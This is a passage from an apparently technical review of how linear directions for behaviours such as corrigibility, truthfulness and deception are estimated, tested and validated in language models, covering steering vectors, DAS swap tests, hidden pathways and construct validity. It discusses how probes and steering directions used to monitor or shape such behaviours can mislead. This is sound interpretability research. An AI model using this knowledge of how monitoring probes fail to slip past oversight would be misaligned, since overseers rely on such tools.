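In another test with new topics and genres, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to compute the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to higher variance in the classifier's scores, but higher variance alone would lower d, because d is divided by the standard deviation.

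The null-space argument is still a valid reason not to treat a successful steering vector as the model's unique representation. But the experiments don't show that a difference of means and a principal component steer equally well. A stronger test would first show that each vector changes behavior much more than random vectors of the same length, then compare the two vectors' effects.

### Similar averages, different questions

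*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives better evidence that different directions can have similar effects, because it includes an unsteered baseline. Its experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviors and attitudes. For each dataset, the author computed a separate difference of means for each of seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a completed answer.

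The cosines between vectors from different prompts ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Averaged over the datasets, every kind of prompt moved the answers toward the intended behavior, and none clearly did better than the others. The estimator was the same throughout, so the result shows that different texts can produce different directions with similar average effects, but not that different estimators would do the same. The comparison also didn't include random vectors.

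The averages also hide disagreement about individual questions. Depending on the prompt, steering moved 29 to 43 percent of the answers the wrong way. If one kind of vector worked well on a dataset, the others usually did too, but their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and some were negatively correlated. Two vectors can therefore produce the same average improvement by changing different answers.

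### Consistent pairs and separated classes

In the same experiments, the author measured the cosine between each pair's difference and the dataset's average difference, D. Datasets with higher average cosines tended to have larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. In the six most steerable datasets, 9.5 to 22.5 percent of answers moved the wrong way, compared with about half in the six least steerable.

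Some estimators should also agree more closely when the pairs are consistent. Suppose all the pair differences have the same length and an average cosine of 0.8 with D. Then at least 0.8², or 64 percent, of their average squared length lies along D, and no direction perpendicular to D can account for more than the remaining 36 percent. The uncentered principal component must have a cosine of at least 0.8 with D, once its sign is set. Agreement between these two estimators might therefore indicate that a behavior is easy to steer, but the experiments did not test this.

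Separation between the classes also predicted success. The author measured separation as the distance between the class averages along D, relative to the standard deviation within the classes. The classes were clearly separated in the most steerable datasets and overlapped in the least steerable ones. Separation along D correlated with separation along the logistic regression direction across the 36 datasets, but its correlation with separation along the Fisher discriminant was not statistically significant.

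The discriminant separated the classes completely even in a dataset for which steering was difficult. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behavior clearly, because the separation was tested on the same 1,000 activations used to compute the direction, and 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions are almost always separable. Testing on held-out texts would show how much of the separation carries over to new data.

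## Can an intervention test show which direction is right?

An intervention test can eliminate directions that have no effect on a behavior, but several different directions can pass it equally well. The idea is to prefer the estimator whose direction changes the model's behavior as the concept predicts. For example, adding a corrigibility direction should make a model more willing to accept correction, and subtracting it should make the model less willing. The result depends on how researchers intervene, how strongly they intervene, which texts they use, and which outputs they count.

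### Four ways to intervene

Researchers can add the direction to an activation, swap the component along it between texts, remove that component, or rotate the activation toward the direction. Rotation keeps the activation's length the same, so the other components shrink as the component along the direction grows. For example, rotating (3, 4) all the way to the first axis gives (5, 0).

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a small network that shows how these tests can disagree. The network takes a number x, stores it as the activation (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second component plus the third, so the output is always x. If x measures how strongly a text shows a behavior, the difference of means between high-x and low-x texts points along (1, 0, 1).

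The table shows the output for a text with x = 1 after each intervention, with every direction scaled to length 1. The swap uses a text with x = 5, so it succeeds if the output becomes 5. Removal succeeds if the output becomes 0.

| Direction | Add, length 1 | Swap | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1), difference of means | 1.71 | 5 | 0 |
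| (1, 1, 0) | 2.41 | 5 | 0 |

If we test directions by adding them to the activations, (0, 1, 0) comes out best, although the second number is 0 in every text. Swapping or removing that component does nothing because it is always 0. Rotating the activations toward the difference of means also does nothing when x is positive, because they all point that way already.

Adding a direction and removing it can also have inconsistent effects when the model's response varies between texts. Suppose the component along the direction is 2 in half of the texts and 0 in the rest. Raising it increases the output in the first half and decreases it by the same amount in the second. Adding the direction to every text then leaves the average output unchanged, but removing it lowers the average because only the first half changes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores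 Identify?*, call this kind of dependence between the size of the edit and the model's response an edit-gradient covariance.

Removing a component by setting it to 0 also creates an activation unlike any the model normally produces if the component is never near 0 in ordinary texts, for example if it ranges from 49 to 51. Replacing the component with its average avoids this.

### Separating a large effect from a specific one

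A large change in behavior is weak evidence for a direction if any intervention of the same size would change behavior as much. Testing random directions of equal length shows how much change to expect from the disturbance alone. A comparison between two estimators should also hold side effects equal, as in Sadeghi and Becker's tests.

Testing a direction on unrelated tasks can reveal whether it affects more than the intended behavior. A corrigibility direction that also makes the model agree with false arithmetic may be a direction for agreeing with the user. Such controls can also change how methods compare. When Arora and colleagues subtracted the effect measured on a control task with arbitrary words, DAS lost its lead in their largest model.

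These controls still don't show how the direction works. In the small network, swapping along (1, 1, 0) produces exactly the right output, but it does so by changing a number that is always 0 in ordinary use. This possibility matters especially for DAS, which searches for directions that produce the right outputs.

### How DAS finds a direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. For a single direction, the training works as follows:

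1. The researcher proposes a variable that the model might compute, chooses a layer and token, and starts with an arbitrary direction w of length 1.
2. The model processes a base text and a source text, giving activations h and h′.
3. The researcher replaces h with h + (w·h′ − w·h)w and lets the model finish processing the base text.
4. A loss compares the output with the one the hypothesis predicts if the variable had its value from the source text.
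5. Gradient descent adjusts w to reduce the loss, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The process then repeats with other pairs.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trained a direction for a binary variable in five passes over the data, using batches of 32 pairs. The usual score for such a direction is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps that give the predicted output.

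Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. The network rotates the inputs (a, b) by 20 degrees, giving the hidden numbers (0.94a − 0.34b, 0.34a + 0.94b), and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) and try to change a to its value from (1, 1), which should change the output to "true". Replacing the first hidden number with its value from (1, 1) gives a sum of only 1.54, so the output doesn't change. Replacing the component along (0.94, 0.34) gives 1.88, and the output changes, because that component equals a. If b is balanced across the two values of a, the difference of means gives the same direction.

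Even perfect swap accuracy doesn't establish which variable a component encodes. In a language task, Geiger and colleagues found a component that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Swaps succeeded 100 percent of the time, but further analysis showed that the component contained the identities of the two words, not the relation between them.

### Can DAS create the mechanism it finds?

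Makelov and colleagues argue that a trained direction can combine two parts that have no effect when swapped separately. One part differs between texts but doesn't affect the output, like the first number in their network. The other affects the output but is the same in all texts, like the second number. A swap along (1, 1, 0) changes the activation (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), using the difference in the first number to set the second. The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it should be, but ordinary texts never produce this activation.

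Training can favor such a combination. For a unit direction (a, b, c), the swap changes the output by (a + c)(2b + c) times the difference in x. Infinitely many directions make this factor 1, which is the correct effect. If training instead rewards the largest possible change, the best direction is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), which has a factor of 2.08 and relies heavily on the unused second number.

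Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt named two people, such as Mary and John, and stopped just before saying which of them received something. After "John gave a bottle of milk to", for example, the correct next word was "Mary". The researchers trained DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names, with the goal of shifting the model's margin between them as far as possible. One search used the hidden numbers of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. This MLP converts 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions can't affect anything later.

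Swapping all the hidden numbers slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name. Swapping along the DAS direction reduced that preference by 46.7 percent, but by only 13.5 percent after the researchers removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the output. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction with a stronger effect. They conclude that swapping along the DAS direction activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use for this task.

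DAS did much better in the residual stream. The direction it found there reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, enough to reverse it on average. The reduction was still 127.5 percent after removing the part of the direction that the main name-copying attention heads couldn't read. The full direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects those heads' attention. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend using DAS in the residual stream and checking the mechanism as well as the output.

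### The developers' reply

Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and argue that distributed representations often overlap with dimensions that later parts of a model don't use. They also show that the test for an illusion can reject (0, 0, 1), the direction that Makelov and colleagues treat as correct in their small network. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector has only 20 percent of the original effect.

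That calculation uses a vector 0.45 units long, but the swap formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling the vector restores the full effect, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. The same happens to (1, 1, 0), because both directions become (0, 2, 1) once we remove the ineffective part and rescale. The test therefore can't distinguish the two in this network, which supports the reply's broader point. It can distinguish directions in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

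Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Swaps along the MLP direction changed the predicted name only 4.2 percent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the margin matters even if the answer doesn't change, because several components can each contribute to the same signal. But a percentage change can make a tiny shift look large. In Wu and colleagues' example, the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, which halves the margin with almost no effect on behavior.

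Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may do no more than return the source text's answer.

Both sides found an effective direction in the residual stream, where researchers also compute most contrastive directions. They mainly disagree about whether a pathway that ordinary texts leave inactive can count as part of the model's representation. Makelov and colleagues point out that (1, 1, 0) plays the role of the correct direction in a rotated version of their small network, but they argue that real models have meaningful boundaries, such as those between attention heads and MLPs, which rule out arbitrary rotations.

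### Hidden pathways planted in real models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway responds only when a later activation goes further in some direction than it does on any test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers stay the same. Switching the pathways off shows which interventions depended on them.

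Liu and Chen intervened in the residual stream on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and choosing "is" or "are". On the pronoun task, they trained DAS with three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their usual range. The pathways supplied more than half of the margin for the answer in 81 to 100 percent of successful swaps. On the verb task, they did so in at most 7 percent of successful swaps in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Intervening in the residual stream therefore does not by itself rule out Makelov and colleagues' concern.

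Strong interventions can activate such pathways even when DAS has never been trained on them. Liu and Chen took directions trained on the original models and scaled the swaps by factors from 0.2 to 4. The same three kinds of pathway then dominated 31 to 77 percent of the pronoun successes. An estimator that needs a stronger intervention may therefore be more likely to succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

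The researchers then looked for signs of hidden pathways in the unmodified models. They limited later neurons to the range seen in ordinary texts with the same answer and measured how much of the margin disappeared. At most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended strongly on unusual activity, whether the researchers swapped whole activations, added a difference of means or used DAS. This is only partly reassuring, because the check misses most cases of one kind. It caught 80 to 94 percent of successes that relied on the three visible kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6 percent when every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual.

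### Features that move the probe and features that move the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined which parts of a truth direction affect behavior. They used TTPD in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with prompts that told the model to answer factual questions incorrectly. Their version of TTPD predicts activations from the truth and negation labels. When the labels are balanced, this gives the difference of means between true and false statements.

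A sparse autoencoder was used to express activations as 16,384 features, which were then ranked in two ways. One ranking was by how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's, and the other was by how much a small change in the feature shifts the model's margin between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though that is more than the two or three expected by chance.

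The table shows what happened when they removed sets of 16 features. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score on actual texts | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest model sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
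| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features close to the probe's direction changed the probe's score more than removing the shared features did, but it flipped only half as many answers. It also took away more of the activation's length (13.9 percent, compared with 5.7 percent), so the size of the intervention doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped. Every output remained a valid "True" or "False".

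The first row limits the conclusion, because its features had the largest effect on both the probe and the answers, and the researchers selected them without using the model's sensitivity. The main problem was looking only at weights, since a feature can closely match the probe's direction and still be almost inactive in real texts. Removing the whole TTPD direction flipped 18.1 percent of the answers, so the direction itself had an effect.

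In a sample of 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. These results don't clearly show an effect on truth, because removing a direction for saying "True" could produce the same pattern.

Tiwari and colleagues left logistic regression out of the main comparison because its most important features depended on the penalty, even though its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent at every setting. Of the 30 features with the largest weights in the probe without a penalty, about 23 were still in the top 30 at a weak penalty, 18 at a stronger one and only 4 at the strongest. TTPD avoids this problem because it has no penalty to set, but choosing it means the study can't show whether a logistic probe would have affected the answers more or less than TTPD did.

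### Why a coefficient doesn't determine an effect

Guo and colleagues prove a general limit on what can be learned about interventions from recorded activations and outputs. In Makelov and colleagues' network, for example, the second number is always 0, so changing its output weight from 2 to −2 leaves every ordinary output unchanged. Any estimator that uses only the recorded activations and outputs therefore gives the same result for both versions of the network, even though adding (0, 1, 0) raises the output in the original and lowers it in the changed version.

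This extreme case can't arise for a difference of means, because that is always a combination of differences between observed activations. It can arise for DAS, as (1, 1, 0) shows. A regression coefficient can mislead even when texts vary along a direction. Suppose two numbers are always equal and the model uses only the second. A regression on the first predicts the output perfectly, with a coefficient of 1, but changing the first number alone has no effect. Changing both together, along the difference of means, does change the output.

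Guo and colleagues measured the gap for sparse-autoencoder features in four language models. For each feature, they fitted a regression that predicted the log-probability of an answer from the feature's score at the last token. They compared the regression coefficient with the average effect of a small change to the feature, calculated from the model's gradients. The median effect was 2.8 to 4.6 percent of the coefficient. They also removed single features. When a removal had an effect, the gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the regression did so in 17 to 35 percent.

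Part of that second contrast comes from how the researchers scored predictions. A regression that reads only the last token predicts no change when a feature is active only at earlier tokens, and they counted such predictions as wrong. They also tested individual features instead of directions computed from contrastive pairs. The experiments therefore confirm that regression coefficients can be badly wrong about effects, but they don't show how the estimators of contrastive directions rank. Gradients predicted the effects of small pushes accurately but failed for most features at five times a feature's largest observed activation.

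### When the test becomes part of the method

Choosing an estimator by its effect on behavior makes the intervention part of the procedure that produces the direction. If a researcher computes ten corrigibility directions and keeps the one that most increases corrigible answers, its success on that test partly reflects the selection. Testing on new texts can show whether the success generalizes, but not whether a different intervention would have selected the same direction. In the small network, testing by adding selects (0, 1, 0), while testing by swapping rules it out and leaves three other directions tied.

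For example, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unusual activity in later layers when training DAS on GPT-2. On the pronoun task with the three visible kinds of pathway, the penalty lowered the success rate from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent, and the share of successes dominated by planted pathways from at least 98.5 percent to less than 5 percent. The model, texts and layer were the same, but changing the definition of a good intervention led to a direction that worked through a different mechanism.

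The test is still useful despite this circularity, because a direction chosen by swaps on multiple-choice questions could fail to change free-text answers. The strongest evidence comes from correctly predicting results that weren't used to choose the direction, such as the effect of another type of intervention or the effect on a related behavior.

### What known internal variables can settle

Synthetic tasks reduce the circularity because researchers know the correct result of each swap in advance. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether the objects are equal in both of two pairs or in neither. Using DAS, they found components for the two equality judgments with 100 percent swap accuracy. Unlike the entailment component, these didn't break down into the identities of the individual objects.

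Such tasks can disprove general claims about estimators and tests. Emneby and colleagues used a synthetic task to show that a probe can decode a variable almost perfectly and still have no effect on the output. Liu and Chen used planted pathways to show that a successful swap can depend on a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Neither result shows how common these problems are in ordinary models, as Liu and Chen acknowledge about their pathways.

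A synthetic task cannot determine which estimator is best for corrigibility, because the ranking depends on how activations vary and how the later layers respond, and the task's designer influences both. Researchers also have not agreed on an internal variable for corrigibility that would give the correct output after a swap. They have to propose an algorithm first, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that the number of possible algorithms is vast, while earlier work tested only a few proposed by hand.

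## Is the estimator part of the behavior's definition or a fallible instrument?

The estimator is part of a direction's definition, because changing it can change the vector, the texts the vector flags and the effect of steering. But no single procedure fully defines a behavior such as corrigibility, so we can still ask how well an estimator measures it.

### The argument from operational definitions

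The argument for making the estimator part of the definition comes from physics. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) argued that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations we use to measure it. Length, for example, is what we find by laying a rod end to end along an object. Surveyors who calculate a distance from the angles between beams of light perform different operations, so in Bridgman's view they measure a different concept, which strictly needs its own name.

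A complete description of measuring with a rod would include the rod's temperature and its exact path from one position to the next. Physicists leave most of this out, and Bridgman accepts the omission only because experience shows that such details don't affect the result. Applied to directions, his view gives a short argument:

1. An operational definition includes every step that can change the result.
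2. Changing the estimator, with the same activations, can change the direction, the texts it flags and its effect on the model.
3. The estimator is therefore part of the operational definition.

The evidence for the second step is strong. In Bajwa and Poesio's test, for example, two directions detected deception equally well but steered very differently. On Bridgman's view, an estimator would count as an operation even though it is only arithmetic done after the measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that he included calculations, which he called "paper-and-pencil" operations.

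The first step needs a limit, because a new sample of texts also changes the direction. Under the first section's assumptions about noise, two researchers who each computed a difference of means from their own 290 texts per class would get directions about 39 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.78). The difference of means and the Fisher discriminant are the same angle apart in the corrigibility example. But the two researchers followed the same recipe, so it would be odd to say that they had defined different behaviors. Bridgman compares results only within experimental error, and differences caused by sampling noise should likewise not count here. The argument then applies only to estimators that would still disagree with unlimited data.

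### What counts as a different result?

Bridgman allowed physicists to keep one name for two procedures if both give the same numbers wherever both apply. He considered this a convenience and warned that more accurate experiments might one day show the two procedures giving different numbers.

Bridgman's rule is easy to apply to length because every procedure gives a number of meters. An estimator gives a vector, but a researcher may care only about the vector's scores or its effects. If two different vectors steer the model identically, a researcher who wants the effect has one result, even though a researcher who wants the vector itself has two. Such vectors therefore count against treating every estimator as a new concept, even by Bridgman's rule. However, Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are only weak evidence that real estimators produce them.

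The labels also limit what the estimator can define. Someone has to decide that consenting to a change counts as corrigible before anyone can compute a difference of means or train a probe. Switching from one of these estimators to the other changes which vector represents corrigibility inside the model, but not which answers count as corrigible.

### Why philosophers rejected strict operationalism

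If a procedure completely defines a concept, it can never measure that concept wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Donald Gillies with this objection to operationalism. Suppose the corrigible answer is option A in every question, so the direction separates answer letters. A strict operationalist has to accept that direction as corrigibility, because the procedure produced it. Most researchers would call it a mistake, which shows that they mean more by "corrigibility" than the procedure.

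The encyclopedia also describes how the eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, at temperatures where no existing thermometer worked. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, he got 12,777 degrees for the welding heat of iron and over 5,000 degrees more for the melting point of cast iron. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that the gap could not be so large, because iron hot enough to weld has already begun to melt. He could reject Wedgwood's figures because temperature was related to other things he knew about, such as melting and fuel consumption.

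The philosopher Carl Hempel worried that Bridgman's rule would multiply concepts without end. Under that rule, the 13 probe penalties that Sadeghi and Becker tried would define 13 kinds of truthfulness, and every value in between would define another. Science would then lose the general concepts it uses to connect findings.

Bridgman admitted in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". A milder version survived in psychology. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that psychologists used operational definitions to state provisionally what they would count as a sign of hunger or anxiety. On this view, the definition of a corrigibility direction must still include the estimator, but researchers can revise the definition if they find that the direction tracks something other than corrigibility.

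### One feature, measured with error

A realist holds that the model contains one feature for the behavior and that estimators recover it with varying accuracy. Researchers often write as if this were true. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a research agenda, describes a successful linear probe as having "localized the concept as a vector in latent space", though it warns that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

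The best argument for realism is that many disagreements between estimators have known causes. The discriminant tilts away from the difference of means because it subtracts formality, and an unpenalized regression puts large weights on components that hardly vary. A realist can treat these as errors to correct, as a physicist corrects a length for the temperature of the measuring rod.

The conversion between filters and patterns supports this reading. Given the covariance, we can compute the discriminant from the difference of means and vice versa, so neither contains information about the behavior that the other lacks. The realist can therefore say that both describe one structure, which we read with the discriminant and change with the difference of means.

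However, the covariance depends on the texts as well as the model. If all the corrigibility texts were equally formal, only independent noise would remain within each class, and the discriminant would coincide with the difference of means, D, even though the model had not changed. The conversion also fails if the covariance comes from different texts from the discriminant. For example, the equally formal texts have an overall covariance of [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. Multiplying the original discriminant, (5, −4), by this covariance gives (10, −4), which is 22 degrees from D. The single structure that the two estimators describe therefore depends on both the model and the texts.

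### Does the same defense work for PCA?

It works for some versions of PCA. When we apply PCA to the pairwise differences without centering, the result v is the top eigenvector of Σ + DDᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the differences. If e is its eigenvalue, the amount by which the matrix stretches v, then

(Σ + DDᵀ)v = ev, and therefore (eI − Σ)v = (D·v)D.

So a researcher who knows Σ and e can recover the direction of D from the principal component. In the corrigibility example with random pairs, v is (1, 0.78), e is 20.2 and Σ is [[10, 8], [8, 10]]. The left side is (4, 0), which lies exactly along D, although v is 38 degrees away from D.

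The recovery fails when v is perpendicular to D, because both sides of the equation are then zero. This happened in the earlier example, where PCA returned (0, 1) and the average difference was (1, 0). When v is almost perpendicular to D, recovery is possible in principle, but a small error in Σ or e can ruin it.

Centering the differences subtracts their mean, D, before PCA begins, so D can't be recovered from the component and Σ. PCA of all activations ignores the labels, so sorting the same texts by formality instead of corrigibility would leave the component and the overall covariance unchanged. We therefore can't use them to determine which of the two behaviors the researcher meant. In both cases, describing PCA as a poor measurement of the behavior is less accurate than describing it as a measurement of something else.

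Realism is harder to defend for truth, because *From Directions to Cones* suggests that several directions control a model's responses to factual statements. A realist can reply that the feature is the whole set of directions, but then an estimator that returns only one can't fully capture it.

### Different questions, different right answers

A pluralist says that reading and steering are separate questions, so the best direction for one may not be the best for the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the usual reason: later layers may never use what a probe decodes.

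Some researchers already work this way. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, used linear probes to find where a model holds information about an image. It then switched to the difference of means to test whether the model uses such directions, trying to make the model describe something that wasn't in the picture. Sadeghi and Becker's results also favor pluralism, since detection and steering worked best at different penalties in all six of their main comparisons.

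Pluralism is less successful if it means that reading and steering each have one right estimator. In the examples and experiments so far, the best reader could change when the texts came from a new source, and the best steering method changed from one task to another. Removal doesn't clearly belong with either reading or steering, because LEACE uses both the discriminant and the difference of means. "Reading" and "steering" each cover several questions, and to answer any of them, a researcher has to specify the texts, outputs and interventions involved.

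A pluralist can also accept that the model has only one feature for the behavior. In the corrigibility example, the behavior shifts activations along a single vector, but the best detector points in a different direction because of formality. The two views conflict only if the realist claims that one vector is best for every use.

### Defining a direction by its job

A pragmatist chooses the direction that does a stated job best and makes no further claim about what is inside the model. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a similar choice about factors, the dimensions psychologists compute to summarize many correlated test scores. Some psychologists treated factors as real dimensions of personality, a claim that requires substantial proof. Others treated them as a convenient frame of reference and judged a factor by how many inferences it supported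 and how directly.

This view avoids Hempel's problem. If two directions work equally well, the pragmatist can use either and has no reason to give them separate names. It also explains why researchers keep a direction that steers well even when they can't say whether the model uses it in ordinary operation.

But a job description usually leaves out part of what the researcher wants. One job might be to make a model call false translations true. In the 13B model Marks and Tegmark tested, a direction from likely and unlikely passages did this almost as well as a direction from true and false statements. A pragmatist could add negated translations to the job to separate the two directions, but the reason for adding them is that truth and likelihood differ. To improve the job description, the pragmatist needs a concept of truth that is wider than the original job.

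As with any direction chosen by an intervention test, the pragmatist also needs results from a task that played no part in the choice.

### What would show that a direction measures the behavior?

Psychologists had the same problem with tests of anxiety or intelligence, where no single outcome settles whether a test is right. A test has what Cronbach and Meehl called construct validity if it measures the attribute, or construct, that it is supposed to reflect. A construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Psychologists gather evidence that a test measures the construct by checking predictions drawn from these laws, and varied predictions count for more than similar ones.

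A corrigibility direction would have to support predictions such as these:

- Free-text replies in which the model accepts being shut down score higher than replies in which it resists.
- Swapping the answer letters in a multiple-choice question hardly changes the scores of the corrigible and incorrigible answers.
- Adding the direction makes the model more willing to accept correction in new kinds of conversation.
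- Adding it doesn't make the model agree that 2 + 2 = 5.

A direction could pass some of these tests and fail others, so Cronbach and Meehl's advice to judge each inference separately, instead of calling a whole test valid, applies here. Many links in the network remain untested. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, note that truthfulness probes can generalize poorly between datasets, but they didn't test whether their own directions generalize to other truthfulness data.

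Construct validity also gives a different rule from Bridgman's for when two procedures measure the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas at room temperature, although no single procedure measures both. Physicists do this because a theory connects the two measurements to one quantity. Similarly, two estimators that give different directions can both measure corrigibility if we can explain how each relates to it.

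We can calculate that relation for the difference of means and the discriminant. With equal class sizes, corrigibility accounts for 17 percent of the variance of scores along the difference of means, formality for 67 percent and noise for the rest. Corrigibility accounts for 36 percent of the variance along the discriminant, and formality for 6 percent. The scores along the difference of means contain much more formality, so the correlation of only 0.68 between the two sets of scores is no reason to think that they measure two kinds of corrigibility.

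The discriminant's negative weight on the second number is not a fault either, because subtracting that number helps cancel an unwanted influence on the score. Psychologists call a variable that does this, but has nothing to do with the construct, a suppressor variable.

A good measure can eventually correct the standard that researchers first used to judge it. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, people first accepted mercury thermometers partly because the readings agreed with what felt hot. They later trusted the thermometer over their skin because of regular melting points, agreement between observers and a theory of heat. Similarly, when a direction disagrees with some of its labels, the labels might be wrong, but showing this would require comparable support from outside the direction's own dataset.

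### Why agreement between estimators is weak evidence

A difference of means, a probe and a principal component are not independent methods, so if all three give nearly the same direction, their agreement is weaker evidence that the direction is real than it may seem.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) distinguish convergent validity, which is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same trait, from reliability, which is agreement between very similar ways. Reliability shows only that the measurement is repeatable. The difference is one of degree, since two methods can share some sources of error but not others.

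In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, clinical psychologists rated themselves and were also rated by staff and teammates. For assertiveness, staff and teammate ratings correlated at 0.71, while self-ratings correlated at 0.48 with staff ratings and 0.46 with teammate ratings. Campbell and Fiske note that the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own, which probably raised the agreement. Staff and teammates also both saw the psychologists from the outside.

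Estimators applied to one contrastive dataset all use the same texts, labels, model, layer and token position. If consent is always option A, they can all agree on a direction for the answer letter rather than for consent. Their agreement shows that the choice of estimator made little difference, but it can't reveal an error in the data.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, studied this problem in language models using the ideas of Cronbach, Meehl, Campbell and Fiske. In one experiment, probes had to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of nurses. In the training texts, 90 percent of the surgeons were men and 90 percent of the nurses were women. Klein compared 70 probes in Qwen2.5-7B, using ten methods at each of seven layers: difference of means, logistic regression with five penalties, and partial least squares (a related regression method) with four settings.

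The best probe had an AUROC of 0.998, and 65 of the 70 were statistically equivalent to it. Klein then changed only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in new biographies. In all 65 probes, this shifted the average occupation score by 9 to 42 percent of the gap between surgeons and nurses, toward the occupation that the training texts linked with the new gender. So the methods agreed on the labels but shared a bias. When the training texts had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the average shift for the most accurate probes was at most 8 percent in either direction.

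Layers and penalties differed along with the estimator, so the range from 9 to 42 percent doesn't isolate the estimator's effect. The shared bias, which came from the training texts, is the more important finding.

### Agreement with the wrong trait

Campbell and Fiske also require discriminant validity, meaning that a measure should not agree too closely with measures of other traits. In a study of animals' drives, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when researchers measured both with an activity wheel, but hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with a different apparatus. The wheel scores evidently depended more on the wheel than on which drive was being tested.

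Klein's restaurant reviews show why the same check matters for probes. The probes were meant to track the reviewer's opinion of the service without being influenced by the opinion of the food. Edits that reversed the opinion of the service moved every highly accurate probe by 84 to 119 percent of the gap between the classes. Edits to the opinion of the food moved these probes by anywhere from −10 to 89 percent. A researcher who checked only the service edits would have found all of them about equally good.

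The remedy doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. In the biography test, Klein chose among the probes by how well they classified the unusual cases, female surgeons and male nurses. This reduced the average effect of gender edits in Qwen from 22 to 13 percent of the gap and lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. But a researcher has to identify the unwanted influence in advance and have labels for it, and the probe may still depend on something nobody thought to check.

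Campbell and Fiske combine both requirements in one table of correlations, with several traits and several methods. For directions, the traits could be corrigibility and formality, and the methods could be multiple-choice questions and free-text conversations written by different people. Researchers would compute a direction for each of the four combinations and score the same new texts with all of them. The two corrigibility scores should correlate with each other more than either does with a formality score, even one whose direction came from the same kind of text. Comparing scores also avoids a problem with comparing angles, which depend on the model's coordinates.

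Steering needs its own version of the test. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) trained probes that recognized their own concepts well and performed at chance on unrelated ones, yet steering one concept still affected others. The paper attributes this to the methods that supplied the steering directions, not to the probes. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares matching vectors for rival ethical frameworks on the same score and finds them interchangeable, so moving the score does not show that a vector represents its own framework.

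Bridgman would give each procedure its own concept, while Campbell and Fiske want several procedures for each concept, because a single procedure can't separate the trait from the method. They require some agreement between procedures, but not perfect agreement. For directions, the most useful second procedure uses different texts or a different kind of outcome, and changing only the estimator adds much less.

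### What a claim about "the refusal direction" must state

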